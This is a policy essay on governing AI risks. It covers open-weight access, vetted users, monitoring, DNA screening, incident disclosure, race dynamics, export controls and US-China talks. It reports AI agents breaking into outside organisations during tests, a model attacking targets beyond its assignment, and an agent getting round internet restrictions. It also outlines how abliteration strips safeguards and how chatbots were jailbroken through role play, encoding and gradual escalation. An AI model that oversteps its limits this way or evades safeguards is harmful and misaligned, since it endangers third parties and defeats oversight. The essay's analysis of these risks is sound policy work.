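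Prunkl and Whittlestone wrote about AI ethics in general, but their questions work well for misuse and existential risk. A terrorist who used an existing chatbot to help make a virus would be relying on present capabilities, but the harm could be extreme, and how much the chatbot would help is uncertain. "Near-term" describes only the capabilities. Loss of control was a concern about future systems when they wrote in 2020, but the break-ins of 2026 made its milder forms a present concern.

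## Who should have access to powerful models under each framing?

Governments worried about terrorists and criminals usually want fewer people to have access to capable AI models. People who fear losing control of AI, or who fear that it will give a few companies and governments too much power, sometimes want wider access. The two groups disagree most about whether developers should release models for anyone to download.

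### Open-weight models

Anyone can download an open-weight model, run it on their own computers and alter it. At the 2023 Bletchley summit, a group chaired by Yi Zeng accepted that such models help research and make AI more transparent, according to the chairs' notes published by the UK government. But the group was particularly concerned about misuse, and warned that nobody could withdraw a dangerous model after release.

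Users can also remove an open model's safeguards. Safety training leaves patterns in a model's weights that lead it to refuse harmful requests, and a technique called "abliteration" finds and cancels them. CBS News' *Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations* describes tests by Tech Against Terrorism on more than 130 models. Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, scored 97 out of 100 for safety before abliteration and about 3 afterwards. The tools are free, and abliterating a smaller model takes only minutes. Open and closed models had similar scores overall, but the abliterated ones failed every time. Apart from one extremist chatbot, the testers found no evidence that terrorists were using the models.

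Adam Hadley, who runs Tech Against Terrorism, told CBS News that he understood the concern about loss of control and existential risk, but that "this has already happened" because people had broken so many open models. He was using "control" in a different sense from most people who worry about extinction. The developer of an abliterated model has lost control over who uses it and how, but the model is, if anything, more likely to follow its user's instructions.

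The effect of restricting open models depends on how far they trail closed ones. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that the best open models had been four months behind on average since January. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, covers only hacking and puts the gap at four to seven months, compared with six to ten months for most of 2025.

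AISI gave the models 70 short tasks and a simulated attack on a company network. On the short tasks, GLM-5.2, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, did about as well as closed models released four months earlier. On the network attack, it matched a closed model released almost seven months earlier. AISI considers this weaker evidence because it had fewer simulated networks than short tasks. The open models were also cheaper. At advertised prices, one long attempt at the network attack cost about $85 with Anthropic's models, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with a DeepSeek model.

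The gap might not stay this narrow. AISI cautions that it cannot tell from its results whether open models will match the large jump in hacking ability that closed models made in April 2026. That summer, Kimi K3 became the best open model at hacking but trailed the leading American systems, according to The Decoder. These measurements also do not cover biology.

#### Delangue and the Belfer paper

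Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, argued for openness at the UN Security Council in September 2026. He said the biggest risk was the "asymmetry of powerful AI", meaning that attackers could have better AI than defenders, and that a handful of companies and countries could have far better AI than anyone else. He based much of his case on an attack by OpenAI's agents on his company in July. When his staff tried to respond with closed models, the safeguards could not distinguish defenders from attackers and blocked the staff, according to *Clément Delangue tells UN Security Council open-source AI helps defenders* (Stanciuc, 2026). They used a version of GLM-5.2 instead.

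Stephen Casper and his co-authors at Harvard expect the first major AI-enabled terrorist attack to involve either an open model or a poorly protected closed one. Casper told the Harvard Gazette that developers of closed models can combine several layers of protection, while developers of open models have far fewer that work reliably. Retraining an open model to remove its safeguards or sharpen its harmful abilities costs a few thousand dollars at most.

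The Belfer Center paper also examines mistakes by model distributors. The largest is Delangue's company, Hugging Face, where Casper found 15,000 uncensored models through keyword searches. Tech Against Terrorism counted more than 29,000 repositories there that advertised such models. Hugging Face therefore has a commercial interest in openness, just as companies that sell access to closed models have an interest in restricting it.

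Delangue and Casper could both be right, because Delangue was describing how his company defended itself against one cyberattack and Casper was predicting where a terrorist attack would come from. A ban on open models would not have prevented the July attack, because the agents ran on closed models inside OpenAI. But a closed model would also have helped Delangue's staff if its developer had approved them as defenders beforehand, so they did not strictly need an open one.

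Dario Amodei of Anthropic doubts that wide access generally favours defenders. He told critics in July 2026 that Anthropic had "never advocated for a ban on open-weights models", and he called those without dangerous capabilities a public good. His main counterexample is biology, where he fears that capable models could help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon with widely available materials, while defending against it would take years, according to The Indian Express' *Why Anthropic backs open-weight AI models*. Vaccinating a country takes much longer than fixing a software flaw, which a company can sometimes do in an afternoon.

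#### Inspection and power

People who worry about misaligned models have a reason to favor openness, because outsiders can study an open model. In July 2026 Nvidia, Microsoft and other companies wrote to American lawmakers that closed models could "fail in ways that outsiders cannot detect", as quoted in CNA's *Nvidia, Microsoft and other tech giants back open-source AI models*. AISI confirms that some safety research requires a model's weights. But a developer could give researchers a closed model's weights under contract, without publishing them. The need for inspection is therefore a stronger argument for giving access to researchers than to everybody.

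Open release could make a severe loss of control harder to reverse. If an AI system copied itself onto computers around the world, its developer might never find and switch off every copy. The same is true of an open-weight model from the day it is released. This matters little while open models are too weak to cause trouble by themselves, but it would be a serious problem if one were both highly capable and misaligned.

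The risk of concentrated power is probably the best reason to favour open models. Sam Altman told the Security Council that anyone who claimed to be AI's only trustworthy steward could use that belief "to justify almost anything else", according to Legit.ng's *OpenAI and Anthropic CEOs Warn UN Security Council* (2026). Open models give people an alternative to relying on such a steward, but they also give governments one. Anthropic could refuse to let the Pentagon use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans, whereas the developer of an open model has no practical way to stop a government from using it for that.

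The two framings also direct attention to different models. War on the Rocks (2026), a security magazine, argued that many "sub-existential" risks will come from freely available models, which are weaker than those of the big laboratories but get less scrutiny. The break-ins of 2026, by contrast, involved the newest closed models. A government that restricted only open models would address terrorism but not the most likely source of a serious loss of control.

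*Beyond the Binary* (2026) rejects a simple choice between open and closed models. Mandatory testing before release is one way to avoid that choice. Shepard and Eastland report in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei rejects open model ban but calls for testing* that Amodei wants it for all sufficiently capable models and that Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, has called for it for cutting-edge ones. People who fear terrorists and people who fear misalignment could both support such tests, but testers would have to treat open and closed models differently. They can judge a closed model with its filters and monitoring in place, but they have to assume that a well-funded group will strip out an open model's safeguards and retrain it. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) therefore recommends treating an open model as dangerous at a lower level of capability than a closed one.

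A closed model that knows a lot about viruses might pass a safety test because its developer blocks dangerous questions, while an open model with the same knowledge would fail. The open model's developer could still release it after removing the relevant research from its training data, but this would also make it less useful to doctors.

### Access for trusted users

Tiered access gives everyone a restricted version of a model and gives vetted people a stronger one. In April 2026 Anthropic gave its Mythos Preview model only to selected organisations, so that they could find and fix flaws in important software before attackers had similar tools. In September OpenAI classified GPT-6 Astra as its first model at the "Critical" level of cyber risk and limited its full hacking capabilities to a small group of testers, Axios reported. The public version refuses advanced hacking requests.

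For misuse, giving trusted defenders early access to the newest closed models is a sensible compromise. If open models are four to seven months behind, defenders have roughly that long to fix the vulnerabilities the closed models can find. The head start is worth less in biology, because a vaccine or a new drug usually takes much longer than seven months to develop. Vetted biologists can still use the time to improve tests and plan treatments.

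The developer also has to approve the right people in time. Closed models refused to help Hugging Face during an attack, even though it is one of the best-known companies in AI. The Indian Express reports that security researchers had already complained that the guardrails on Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 stopped them from using the models for defensive work. A small hospital would find it harder to get approval than a large bank, although it probably needs the help more. Each new member also adds someone who might leak or sell access, or lose a password.

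Tiered access does not stop a model from misbehaving when trusted users run it. Mythos 5 was among the Anthropic models that broke into three outside organisations during the company's own tests, according to Anadolu Agency. The testers were authorised to use it, so vetting them better would not have prevented the break-ins.

AISI's tests of Astra before its release illustrate the same problem. With OpenAI's cyber filters switched off, the model completed an unrequested attack on targets outside its assignment in 29.2 per cent of runs, according to The Next Web. The figure for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, was 6.3 per cent. These attacks took place in simulation, but trusted defenders are the people most likely to get a model with such filters relaxed. Many of them work inside the networks of banks, power companies and governments, where a misaligned model could do more damage than on an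 ordinary customer's laptop.

A small group of users has one advantage for control, because a developer can withdraw a model from 50 organisations more easily than from millions of people. But to address loss of control properly, the developer would also have to limit what the model can do, for example by requiring a person to approve each of the model's attempts to reach a new computer.

People concerned about power object that somebody has to choose the trusted group. At present the companies mostly make that choice, and they are mostly American. Delangue's complaint about a few companies and a few countries applies to this arrangement. A public authority with published criteria and a right of appeal would be fairer, but a government could use it to reward its friends.

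### Watching the users

Casper describes how a developer could respond to a ChatGPT user who asks more than one or two questions about biological hazards. Software would detect the pattern, and the company would restrict the account without telling its owner (shadow banning). Identity checks would make it harder for the same person to open another account. In serious cases, the company could alert the police. OpenAI's safety team recommended doing so before one attack, but the company did not.

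The GAO's test of four chatbots shows why companies might want to monitor whole conversations. All four refused at first. The investigators then used role play, wrote requests in code, or began with harmless-looking questions and moved gradually towards the harmful one, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *A Weak First Lock* (2026). A filter that examines one message at a time may miss that gradual approach. Monitoring the whole conversation gives the company a better chance of catching it, but the company must keep and analyse much more of what its customers write.

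Even accurate software would flag many innocent users. Suppose a company has 100 million users and 100 of them are planning an attack. Its software identifies 99 per cent of the plotters and wrongly flags one innocent user in 1,000. It would flag 99 plotters and about 100,000 innocent people, or roughly 1,000 false alarms for every plotter. If the company sent all those names to the police, officers would waste most of their time questioning innocent people such as novelists, nurses and chemistry students. If staff reviewed the cases first, the police would get fewer false reports, but employees would read thousands of private conversations.

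Some dangerous uses would not look suspicious. Former Boko Haram members said in interviews that AI had helped them learn to jump motorcycles over defensive trenches, Homeland Security Newswire reports. A stunt rider might ask the same questions. They also said the group used leading commercial systems, so terrorists do not always choose the models that are hardest to monitor. Monitoring could therefore catch some attackers, but strict rules might push careful ones towards open models, which send nothing back to the developer. These models would also attract law-abiding people who want privacy.

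Identity checks do little to prevent loss of control, because the agents that attacked Hugging Face were not working for a customer. Monitoring helps more if it covers the model's actions. Casper recommends software that tracks an agent's long series of steps. Such software could detect an agent that had abandoned its assigned task as well as one working for a criminal. The most serious incidents of 2026 began in companies' own tests, and monitoring those tests this way would intrude on hardly anybody.

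The danger to liberty is greatest after an attack. An opinion article in Breaking Defense predicts that a major AI-enabled attack could lead governments to mandate data collection and surveillance and to limit the distribution of models. A parliament that writes such rules within weeks of an attack is unlikely to limit them carefully. Parliaments could decide before an attack how long companies may keep conversations, what justifies a report to the police, and whether officials need a warrant to search the records, which a government could also use to identify its critics.

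### Protection outside the model

Restricting access becomes less effective as more organisations learn to build capable models. Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) report in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* that the computing needed to train OpenAI's GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in 2020, and that two years later another company offered the same performance for a tenth of that. They recommend that governments, as well as restricting access, reduce the harm a capability can do once people have it, which they call adaptation.

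For example, a criminal might use AI to write convincing emails to a company's staff, hoping that one of them will give away a password. The company can make staff addresses harder to find, so that the attack is harder to start (avoidance). It can train staff to recognise such emails and give few of them access to sensitive files, so that the attempt fails (defence). If the criminal gets in anyway, false documents on the company's servers can make the stolen information less useful (remedy). For attacks on critical infrastructure, Bernardi and colleagues suggest shared warnings, AI-assisted defence, spare capacity and plans for rapid repair.

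None of these measures depends on who the attacker is. Fixing a flaw in a hospital's software keeps out a ransomware gang, a foreign intelligence service and an AI agent that has got out of its test environment. After measuring the gap between open and closed models, AISI advised organisations to get the basics of security right and use AI in their defence. But AI can now find flaws faster than many organisations can fix them. A hospital may depend on a scanner whose maker no longer updates its software, and switching the scanner off also harms patients.

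Companies that make synthetic DNA can provide a similar barrier against biological weapons. They compare each order with the genetic sequences of dangerous organisms and check that the customer has a legitimate reason for ordering. These checks work the same way whether the customer got the idea from a textbook, an open model or an AI system that was giving them instructions.

But screening has gaps. A buyer could split an order between suppliers or use one that does not screen, and the rule in Trump's AI plan applies only to institutions with federal research money. In 2025 Microsoft researchers showed that AI could redesign toxic proteins so that some screening software missed them, and suppliers then improved the software. Screening also does nothing about bombs. The GAO's chatbots planned conventional attacks. Defences against those include checks on explosives and security at likely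 targets. *A Weak First Lock* argues that such defences determine how much the chatbots' failures matter, and it calls most of them unfinished.

People with very different fears can support this kind of protection. It also makes open models less dangerous, so a government that invests in it can restrict them less. At Bletchley, a group chaired by the British technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, thought society might need more resilience if capable AI became common.

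The protection is weakest against the most extreme dangers. A system far more capable than people might get around every barrier they had thought of. If Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is right, some invention might defeat every defence. DNA screening and repaired software also wouldn't stop people from gradually handing decisions to AI, or an elected leader from using it to stay in power.

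### Secrecy and disclosure

The GAO did not publish the prompts that had defeated the chatbots' safeguards, and it left out where one plan placed a vehicle bomb so that its report could not serve as a blueprint. Both omissions are reasonable precautions against terrorists. The GAO also withheld the names of the four chatbots, calling them A to D. This does little to stop an attacker, who can try all four, and it prevents customers and legislators from learning which company's product did worst.

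American policy has moved towards secrecy in assessing models' hacking abilities. *Guardrails Under Test* reports that Trump's June 2026 order told agencies to develop a classified process for measuring these abilities and deciding which models count as high-risk. The article objects that developers test safety in private, against standards they set themselves, and need not publish the results. California requires the largest developers to publish summaries of their risk assessments, but outside researchers cannot check a result from a summary.

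Misalignment is much harder to study in secret, because researchers need to see what a model did. After OpenAI's agents took about 17,600 actions against Delangue's company, Hugging Face, he asked the Security Council for mandatory sharing of full agent traces, the step-by-step records of an agent's actions. He also said similar incidents had happened inside leading laboratories months before, and OpenAI has since confirmed that its agents were involved in an earlier attack on RubyGems, which distributes software to programmers. If OpenAI had disclosed that attack promptly, Hugging Face might have been better prepared.

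A full trace can be both useful and dangerous because it is complete. It may record the moment when an agent decided to ignore its instructions, which a misalignment researcher needs to see. The same file may also contain customers' private data and working code for breaking into a common type of server, which a criminal would want.

Security researchers already handle software flaws by telling the maker first and publishing the details after it has had time to fix them. AI companies could similarly announce promptly that an incident had happened and what kind of behaviour was involved, give complete records to vetted outside researchers, and publish edited versions once the affected organisations were safe. Biology is harder, because there may be no fix that makes a dangerous method safe to publish. Casper says that the lack of open research on biological and chemical terrorism is one reason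 its likelihood is so uncertain.

The company involved should not decide alone what to withhold, because it could easily describe embarrassing details as dangerous. An independent body could check each deletion, but its members would need access to the dangerous material.

The table sets the measures against the three fears that have shaped the debate over access.

| Measure | Fear of terrorists and criminals | Fear of losing control of AI | Fear of concentrated power |
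|---|---|---|---|
| Restrict open-weight models | Supports it, especially for biology and hacking | Divided: outsiders can inspect open models, but nobody can recall them | Mostly opposes it |
| Give the strongest capabilities only to vetted users | Supports it | Gains little, because the model may misbehave inside the trusted group | Distrusts whoever chooses the group |
| Check identities, monitor users and report some to the police | Supports it | Gains little unless companies also monitor the model's actions, including in their own tests | Opposes it or wants strict legal limits |
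| Screen DNA orders and repair software faster | Supports it | Supports it, but expects it to fail against a far more capable system | Has little reason to object |
| Keep dangerous findings secret | Supports it for methods of attack | Wants researchers to see full records of what models did | Wants the public to know which companies failed |

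## Should a government race, restrict rivals or slow down?

A government can make access rules only for developers under its authority. The United States and China can't order each other's laboratories to hold back a model. Each has to decide whether to develop AI as fast as it can, try to slow the other down, or go more slowly itself and hope the other follows. The best choice depends partly on which danger its officials fear most.

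### Two games

Two small games show why. In each, countries A and B choose at the same time to race or to "pace", which means developing AI slowly enough for safety work to keep up. The payoffs are invented, higher numbers are better, and A's number comes first.

In the first game, each country mainly fears what a hostile rival would do with better AI.

| Invented payoffs: fear of a hostile rival | B paces | B races |
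|---|---|---|
| **A paces** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B paces, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by pacing. If B races, A gets 1 by racing and 0 by pacing. Racing is one point better either way, so both countries race and get 1 each, although each would get 3 if both paced. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

In the second game, the main danger is unsafe AI, which could harm both countries no matter who builds it.

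| Invented payoffs: fear of unsafe AI | B paces | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A paces** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **A races** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Winning the race is now worth only 3, because the winner also faces the danger. A does best by pacing if B paces and by racing if B races. With these numbers, A should pace if it thinks B is more than 50% likely to pace. This game is called a stag hunt, after Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a stag only if none of them runs off after a hare.

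Verification, meaning reliable evidence of what the other side is doing, can be enough in the second game, because A only needs to be fairly confident about B. Verification alone achieves nothing in the first game, because if A knows that B is pacing, it also knows that it can win by racing. Inspectors would help there only if cheating were penalized. Suppose a country caught racing loses two points. If the inspectors catch more than half of all cheats, the expected loss exceeds the one point gained by racing, and both countries should pace.

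Repeating the first game could also discourage racing. A country that raced would get 4 once, but then 1 instead of 3 in each later round if its rival raced too. That threat would not deter a country if the first victory were final, as many people expect it would be with superintelligence.

Real governments don't know which of the two games they are in. Even if A were certain that B would pace, it should pace only if it thought the second game was more likely than the first. Whether a government should race therefore depends partly on how likely it thinks it is that misalignment is a serious danger.

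The games leave out companies, terrorists and third countries, and neither country starts ahead. Each country either races or paces, though a real one could slow down only its riskiest projects. The payoffs ignore everyone outside the two countries. Neither country can hold the other back, though the United States has tried to do this to its rivals.

### Export controls

The United States first restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China in 2022, citing national security, according to Gulf News' *China warns US against imposing a 'technological iron curtain' through export curbs*. It later extended the rules to stop Chinese companies from buying chips through overseas affiliates. On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department tightened them again, partly to stop Chinese companies from renting computing power in other countries' data centres. The H200 is the most capable Nvidia chip China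 can buy under licence, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said China was ordering few of them (The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*).

Gulf News says the newest controls have reportedly slowed work on some Chinese models. But Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, told Congress on 3 December that he believed people were smuggling computers containing his company's chips. Chinese companies are also switching to domestic chips. Alibaba is training its next flagship model on its own chips, and DeepSeek is reportedly using Huawei's, though Bessent thinks China's chip industry is probably many years behind.

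Slowing a hostile rival has an obvious benefit for a government that fears that rival, but if the government fears unsafe AI, the benefit depends on how the extra time is used. A lead of several months would let an American company stop to repair a misaligned model without falling behind. If the company uses the lead to go faster instead, restricting the rival mostly changes who takes the risk.

Export controls also make cooperation harder. On 1 December, China's commerce ministry called the rules on chips and remote computing an attempt to suppress Chinese AI (HK01, 2026). Three days later, China's foreign ministry accused the United States of abusing export controls.

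Chip controls do little to stop terrorists directly, because running or retraining an existing open-weight model takes relatively little hardware. They may help indirectly by slowing Chinese companies, which make some of the most capable open models, and so delaying terrorists' access to more capable ones. China might also restrict some exports for its own reasons. It has proposed controls on Chinese AI tools that can hack and were trained with sensitive data.

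Lianhe Zaobao (2026) reported that some members of Congress want exported chips to transmit their location. This would help the United States catch smugglers and could also help verify an agreement to slow AI development, since large training runs need many chips in one place. China would probably refuse to rely on chips that transmitted their location to Washington. In 2025 its regulators summoned Nvidia over suspected back doors in an earlier chip.

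### Deterrence and non-proliferation

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) is the most ambitious attempt to address the different fears in one strategy. Dan Hendrycks runs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang then ran the data company Scale AI. They identify rival states, terrorists and uncontrolled AI systems as threats to national security, and propose responding with deterrence, non-proliferation and competitiveness.

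Deterrence is meant to restrain the great powers. A state that rushes to build superintelligence could lose control of it and endanger every other state, or keep control and dominate them. Its rivals therefore have a reason to stop the project, perhaps by secretly corrupting its training runs or, at the extreme, by bombing its data centres. Hendrycks and colleagues call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the cold war's mutual assured destruction, and think that something like it already exists. To keep it stable, they want states to make clear which actions would provoke which responses, build data centres far from cities, and let rivals see some of what happens inside them.

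In the first game, sabotage would add the penalty for racing that is otherwise missing. In the second, it would partly protect a country that slowed down from one that didn't.

Sabotage would not deter terrorists, so Hendrycks and colleagues rely on non-proliferation against them. They want governments to track advanced chips as they track uranium, and to protect the weights of the best models from theft. AI companies would have to detect and block malicious users. Their term "rogue actors" includes small pariah states as well as terrorist groups. The third policy, competitiveness, includes making chips at home, so that a crisis over Taiwan could not cut off the supply.

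Jason Ross Arnold argued in the online magazine AI Frontiers in 2025 that superintelligence deterrence had an "observability problem", because states would struggle to tell when a rival had gone too far. Satellites can detect a missile launch, but they can't show how much a model has learned, and an algorithmic advance might need no new building. So a government could miss a dangerous project or sabotage a harmless one.

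Another objection is that sabotage could start a war, a concern that Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND raised in 2025. Mutual assured destruction deters the use of nuclear weapons, whereas MAIM would require a state to attack a nuclear power for doing research. Hendrycks and colleagues mention that the United States considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. It decided not to, even though China had no nuclear weapons until it tested its first bomb in 1964. American leaders would have even more reason to hesitate now that China can retaliate with nuclear weapons.

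MAIM is also poorly suited to the known cases of lost control. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test of hacking skill, which no foreign government would have regarded as a bid for world domination. The attack would have been over before a rival could have identified the danger and prepared to sabotage the project. The comparison of chips with uranium also no longer holds once a company publishes a model's weights.

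Wang, who has since become Meta's chief AI officer, now sounds less sure that people could control superintelligence. On 22 November 2026 he wrote that it was "hard to imagine a world where humanity maintains control" of systems a thousand times more capable than people, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. If he is right, stopping one country from getting superintelligence first is not enough, because two countries that reached it together would face the same problem of control.

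### Calls to slow down

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei of Anthropic published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. According to the news agency ANI, he proposed that AI companies let outside evaluators work inside them, that the industry coordinate how fast it advances, and that countries cooperate. Sam Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier". Anthropic promised to admit the evaluators whatever others did, and OpenAI said it would do the same.

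The evaluators would make it easier to check what a company was doing, but they wouldn't slow it down. The two measures that might slow it down depend on other people agreeing. Putting the evaluators first makes sense for someone who thinks he is in the second game, because rivals have to be able to trust each other before they can safely go slower. Anthropic also gives up little in the meantime.

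Amodei and Altman each published another appeal for caution on 30 November, according to DonanımHaber's *Çinli uzmanlar, OpenAI ve Anthropic'in yapay zekâyı yavaşlatma çağrısına karşı çıktı*. One of their concerns is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to design and train better ones. The process might be hard to predict or control if each generation sped up work on the next.

The companies had already stopped some of their own work after the break-ins:

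- In August OpenAI said that it had paused part of its training for two weeks, and it kept its largest planned run of that kind on hold until 28 August.
- Anthropic halted outside tests of its models' hacking ability and suspended some riskier training for several weeks.
- In September OpenAI stopped training and testing its most capable models with tools after an agent got round internet restrictions, the Press Trust of India reported. It said that it would resume when it was confident in additional safeguards.
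- OpenAI also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in tests, according to Reuters.

These pauses show that a company can stop without waiting for a treaty, but they are weak evidence that companies would stop for long while a competitor carried on. Semafor reported that in February Anthropic had dropped its promise to pause whenever its safeguards were inadequate, and would now pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors.

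A short pause would use up little of the United States' lead over China. Epoch AI estimates that the best open models, many of which are Chinese, are roughly four months behind the leading models. If China is about that far behind, a two-week pause would use up about 12 per cent of the lead, even if Chinese companies worked at full speed throughout, and a four-month pause would use up all of it.

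#### Would China gain?

Trump opposes slowing down because he does not want to give up American leadership to China, according to the Russian news site SIA. Bessent similarly said that the American laboratories' lead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that people were using in cyberattacks. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta suggested that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, saying that his company had delayed a model on its own over safety and security concerns.

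Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic congresswoman, drew the opposite conclusion from Wang's essay. She wants Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence, and thinks this "can't wait until 2027". Her argument is strongest if a country that races endangers itself as much as others, and weaker if the main danger is what China's government would do with a lead.

Remarks at a forum in Hong Kong that week gave some support to people who doubt that China would slow down. Gao Wen, who sits on China's national AI advisory committee, put development first and said China should not hold back its AI industry because of particular worries. Gong Ke, who heads a Chinese institute on AI strategy, said scientific evidence and market conditions should guide progress, not appeals from powerful people with a stake in the matter. Some American critics also distrust the companies because they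 have a stake in it.

But Gao would restrict systems that could exceed their design limits or change their own goals, and Gong suggested safety standards and compulsory incident reports like those in civil aviation. A third speaker, Xue Lan of Tsinghua University, said that recursive self-improvement had already begun. All three are experts rather than ministers, and China's government may not follow their advice. Still, their comments suggest that Chinese and American officials could agree more easily on restricting particular kinds of system than on how fast to develop AI.

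### What each side says it fears

Wasil and Durgin (2024), in *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance*, collected public statements by American and Chinese officials and experts. They found worries on both sides about sudden runaway progress and about systems that escape control. A Chinese technical standard, for example, told providers to be cautious with models that could deceive people or copy or modify themselves. Wasil and Durgin looked for statements that took extreme risks seriously, so their collection can't show how common such views were.

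The table adds more recent statements to theirs.

| Fear | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| The other country | Chinese models used in cyberattacks; military benefits from American chips | American controls meant to suppress Chinese AI |
| Terrorists and criminals | AI-assisted weapons, hacking and fraud | Misuse by terrorists and extremists |
| Loss of control | Models that hack in unintended ways; AI that starts major military operations by itself | Models that deceive or copy themselves; AI that is not "always under human control" |
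| Political content | No comparable concern in Wasil and Durgin's collection | Content that incites subversion or threatens the socialist system |

Chinese standards list both promoting terrorism and calling for the overthrow of the socialist system as dangerous content. An American official and a Chinese official could therefore agree to fight AI misuse and mean quite different things by it.

### The dialogue and the incident channel

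In Beijing in May 2026, Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to new talks on AI safety, two years after officials from the two countries held a first round in Geneva under Biden. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reports that former American officials thought the talks would serve US security by giving Washington insight into China's progress and vulnerabilities. This gives a government a reason to talk to a rival even if it expects to race that rival.

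Bessent and China's vice-premier, He Lifeng, led the first session in September. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reported that it was part of their trade negotiations. This arrangement helps because the two men already meet regularly. But trade officials know less about cyberattacks than soldiers or intelligence officers do, and a quarrel over tariffs could interrupt the talks.

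At the end of Xi's visit to Washington on 25 September, the US and Chinese governments announced a permanent dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a communication channel for AI incidents. The two statements, as quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), are almost identical, except that the American one uses "Super Intelligence" and the Chinese one uses "AI". Neither quoted passage defines an incident. Three days later, China's foreign ministry said China still wants the UN to be the main forum for governing AI (Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026)). Trump, by contrast, rejects any "globalist" regulation.

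The channel would be most useful when nobody knows whether an attack is misuse or loss of control. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes the researcher Christopher LaRoche, who imagines AI agents getting into sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure. He writes that it is unclear how one government would assure the other that the intrusion was not a deliberate attack.

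A phone call might not be enough. OpenAI didn't realise at first that its own agents had attacked Hugging Face, so the American government could not have told anyone. A government that had ordered an attack could also blame a runaway agent. To be believed, the caller might have to share the agent's records, which could reveal secrets about the model. The other side might also refuse to answer, as China's defence minister did in February 2023 when his American counterpart called after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon.

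#### What the November meetings produced

Before the leaders met again in Shenzhen, Bessent said he expected the US and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. He also expected a direct channel for warning each other about serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

After the meeting on 19 November, he announced that Trump and Xi had agreed that neither country should launch a major military operation without human involvement. This agreement is broader than the 2024 statement by Biden and Xi, which covered only nuclear weapons, but VOA reports that it did not appear in any written statement from the talks. In its account, China said that AI should stay under human control but did not mention military limits, according to volny.centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat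 algoritmus*. Neither government has explained how it would monitor compliance (TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*).

The next session of the AI dialogue was set for 27 November, according to United Daily News' *中美人工智慧對話 登場* (2026). On 24 November, Abiri's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) suggested that the two countries next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. The session's results, if it went ahead as planned, were still unclear in early December. Trump and Xi were expected to meet again that month at the G20 summit in Miami.

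### Is it easier to agree about terrorists?

Hendrycks and colleagues argue that every country has an interest in limiting what terrorists can do with AI. This argument is persuasive for biological weapons. Neither the United States nor China gains if a terrorist group gets help with a virus, and an epidemic that started in one country would soon reach the other. Both could make their DNA suppliers screen orders without slowing down their AI companies, and neither would have much reason to cheat.

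Hacking is harder to agree on, because both governments do it. Anthropic has accused a group backed by the Chinese state of using Claude to break into organisations. American officials could not share everything they know about AI-assisted hacking without giving away useful methods. The two governments also disagree about who counts as a terrorist. In 2020 the United States removed the East Turkestan Islamic Movement, a Uyghur group, from one of its terrorism lists, while China continued to treat it as a terrorist organisation.

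In theory, a shared fear of losing control of AI should help rival countries agree, because a country that loses control of its own AI is among the first in danger. This is the situation in the second game. But officials must believe in the danger before they will agree, and the obvious precautions would require them to slow down or let a rival inspect their most valuable laboratories.

Even so, the leaders' main statements on AI since 2024 have been about human control rather than terrorism. Their promises of human control over nuclear strikes and major military operations require little sacrifice from them and no change at any AI laboratory. A promise to keep people in charge of training more capable models would be harder to make.

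Practical measures against bioterrorism look like the easier place to start. The two governments could agree on DNA screening and tests of whether models give dangerous biological advice without revealing much about their best systems. But neither would learn from this whether the other's next model was likely to escape. To find out, they would need to discuss tests for deception and self-copying, and report incidents that had embarrassed their own companies.
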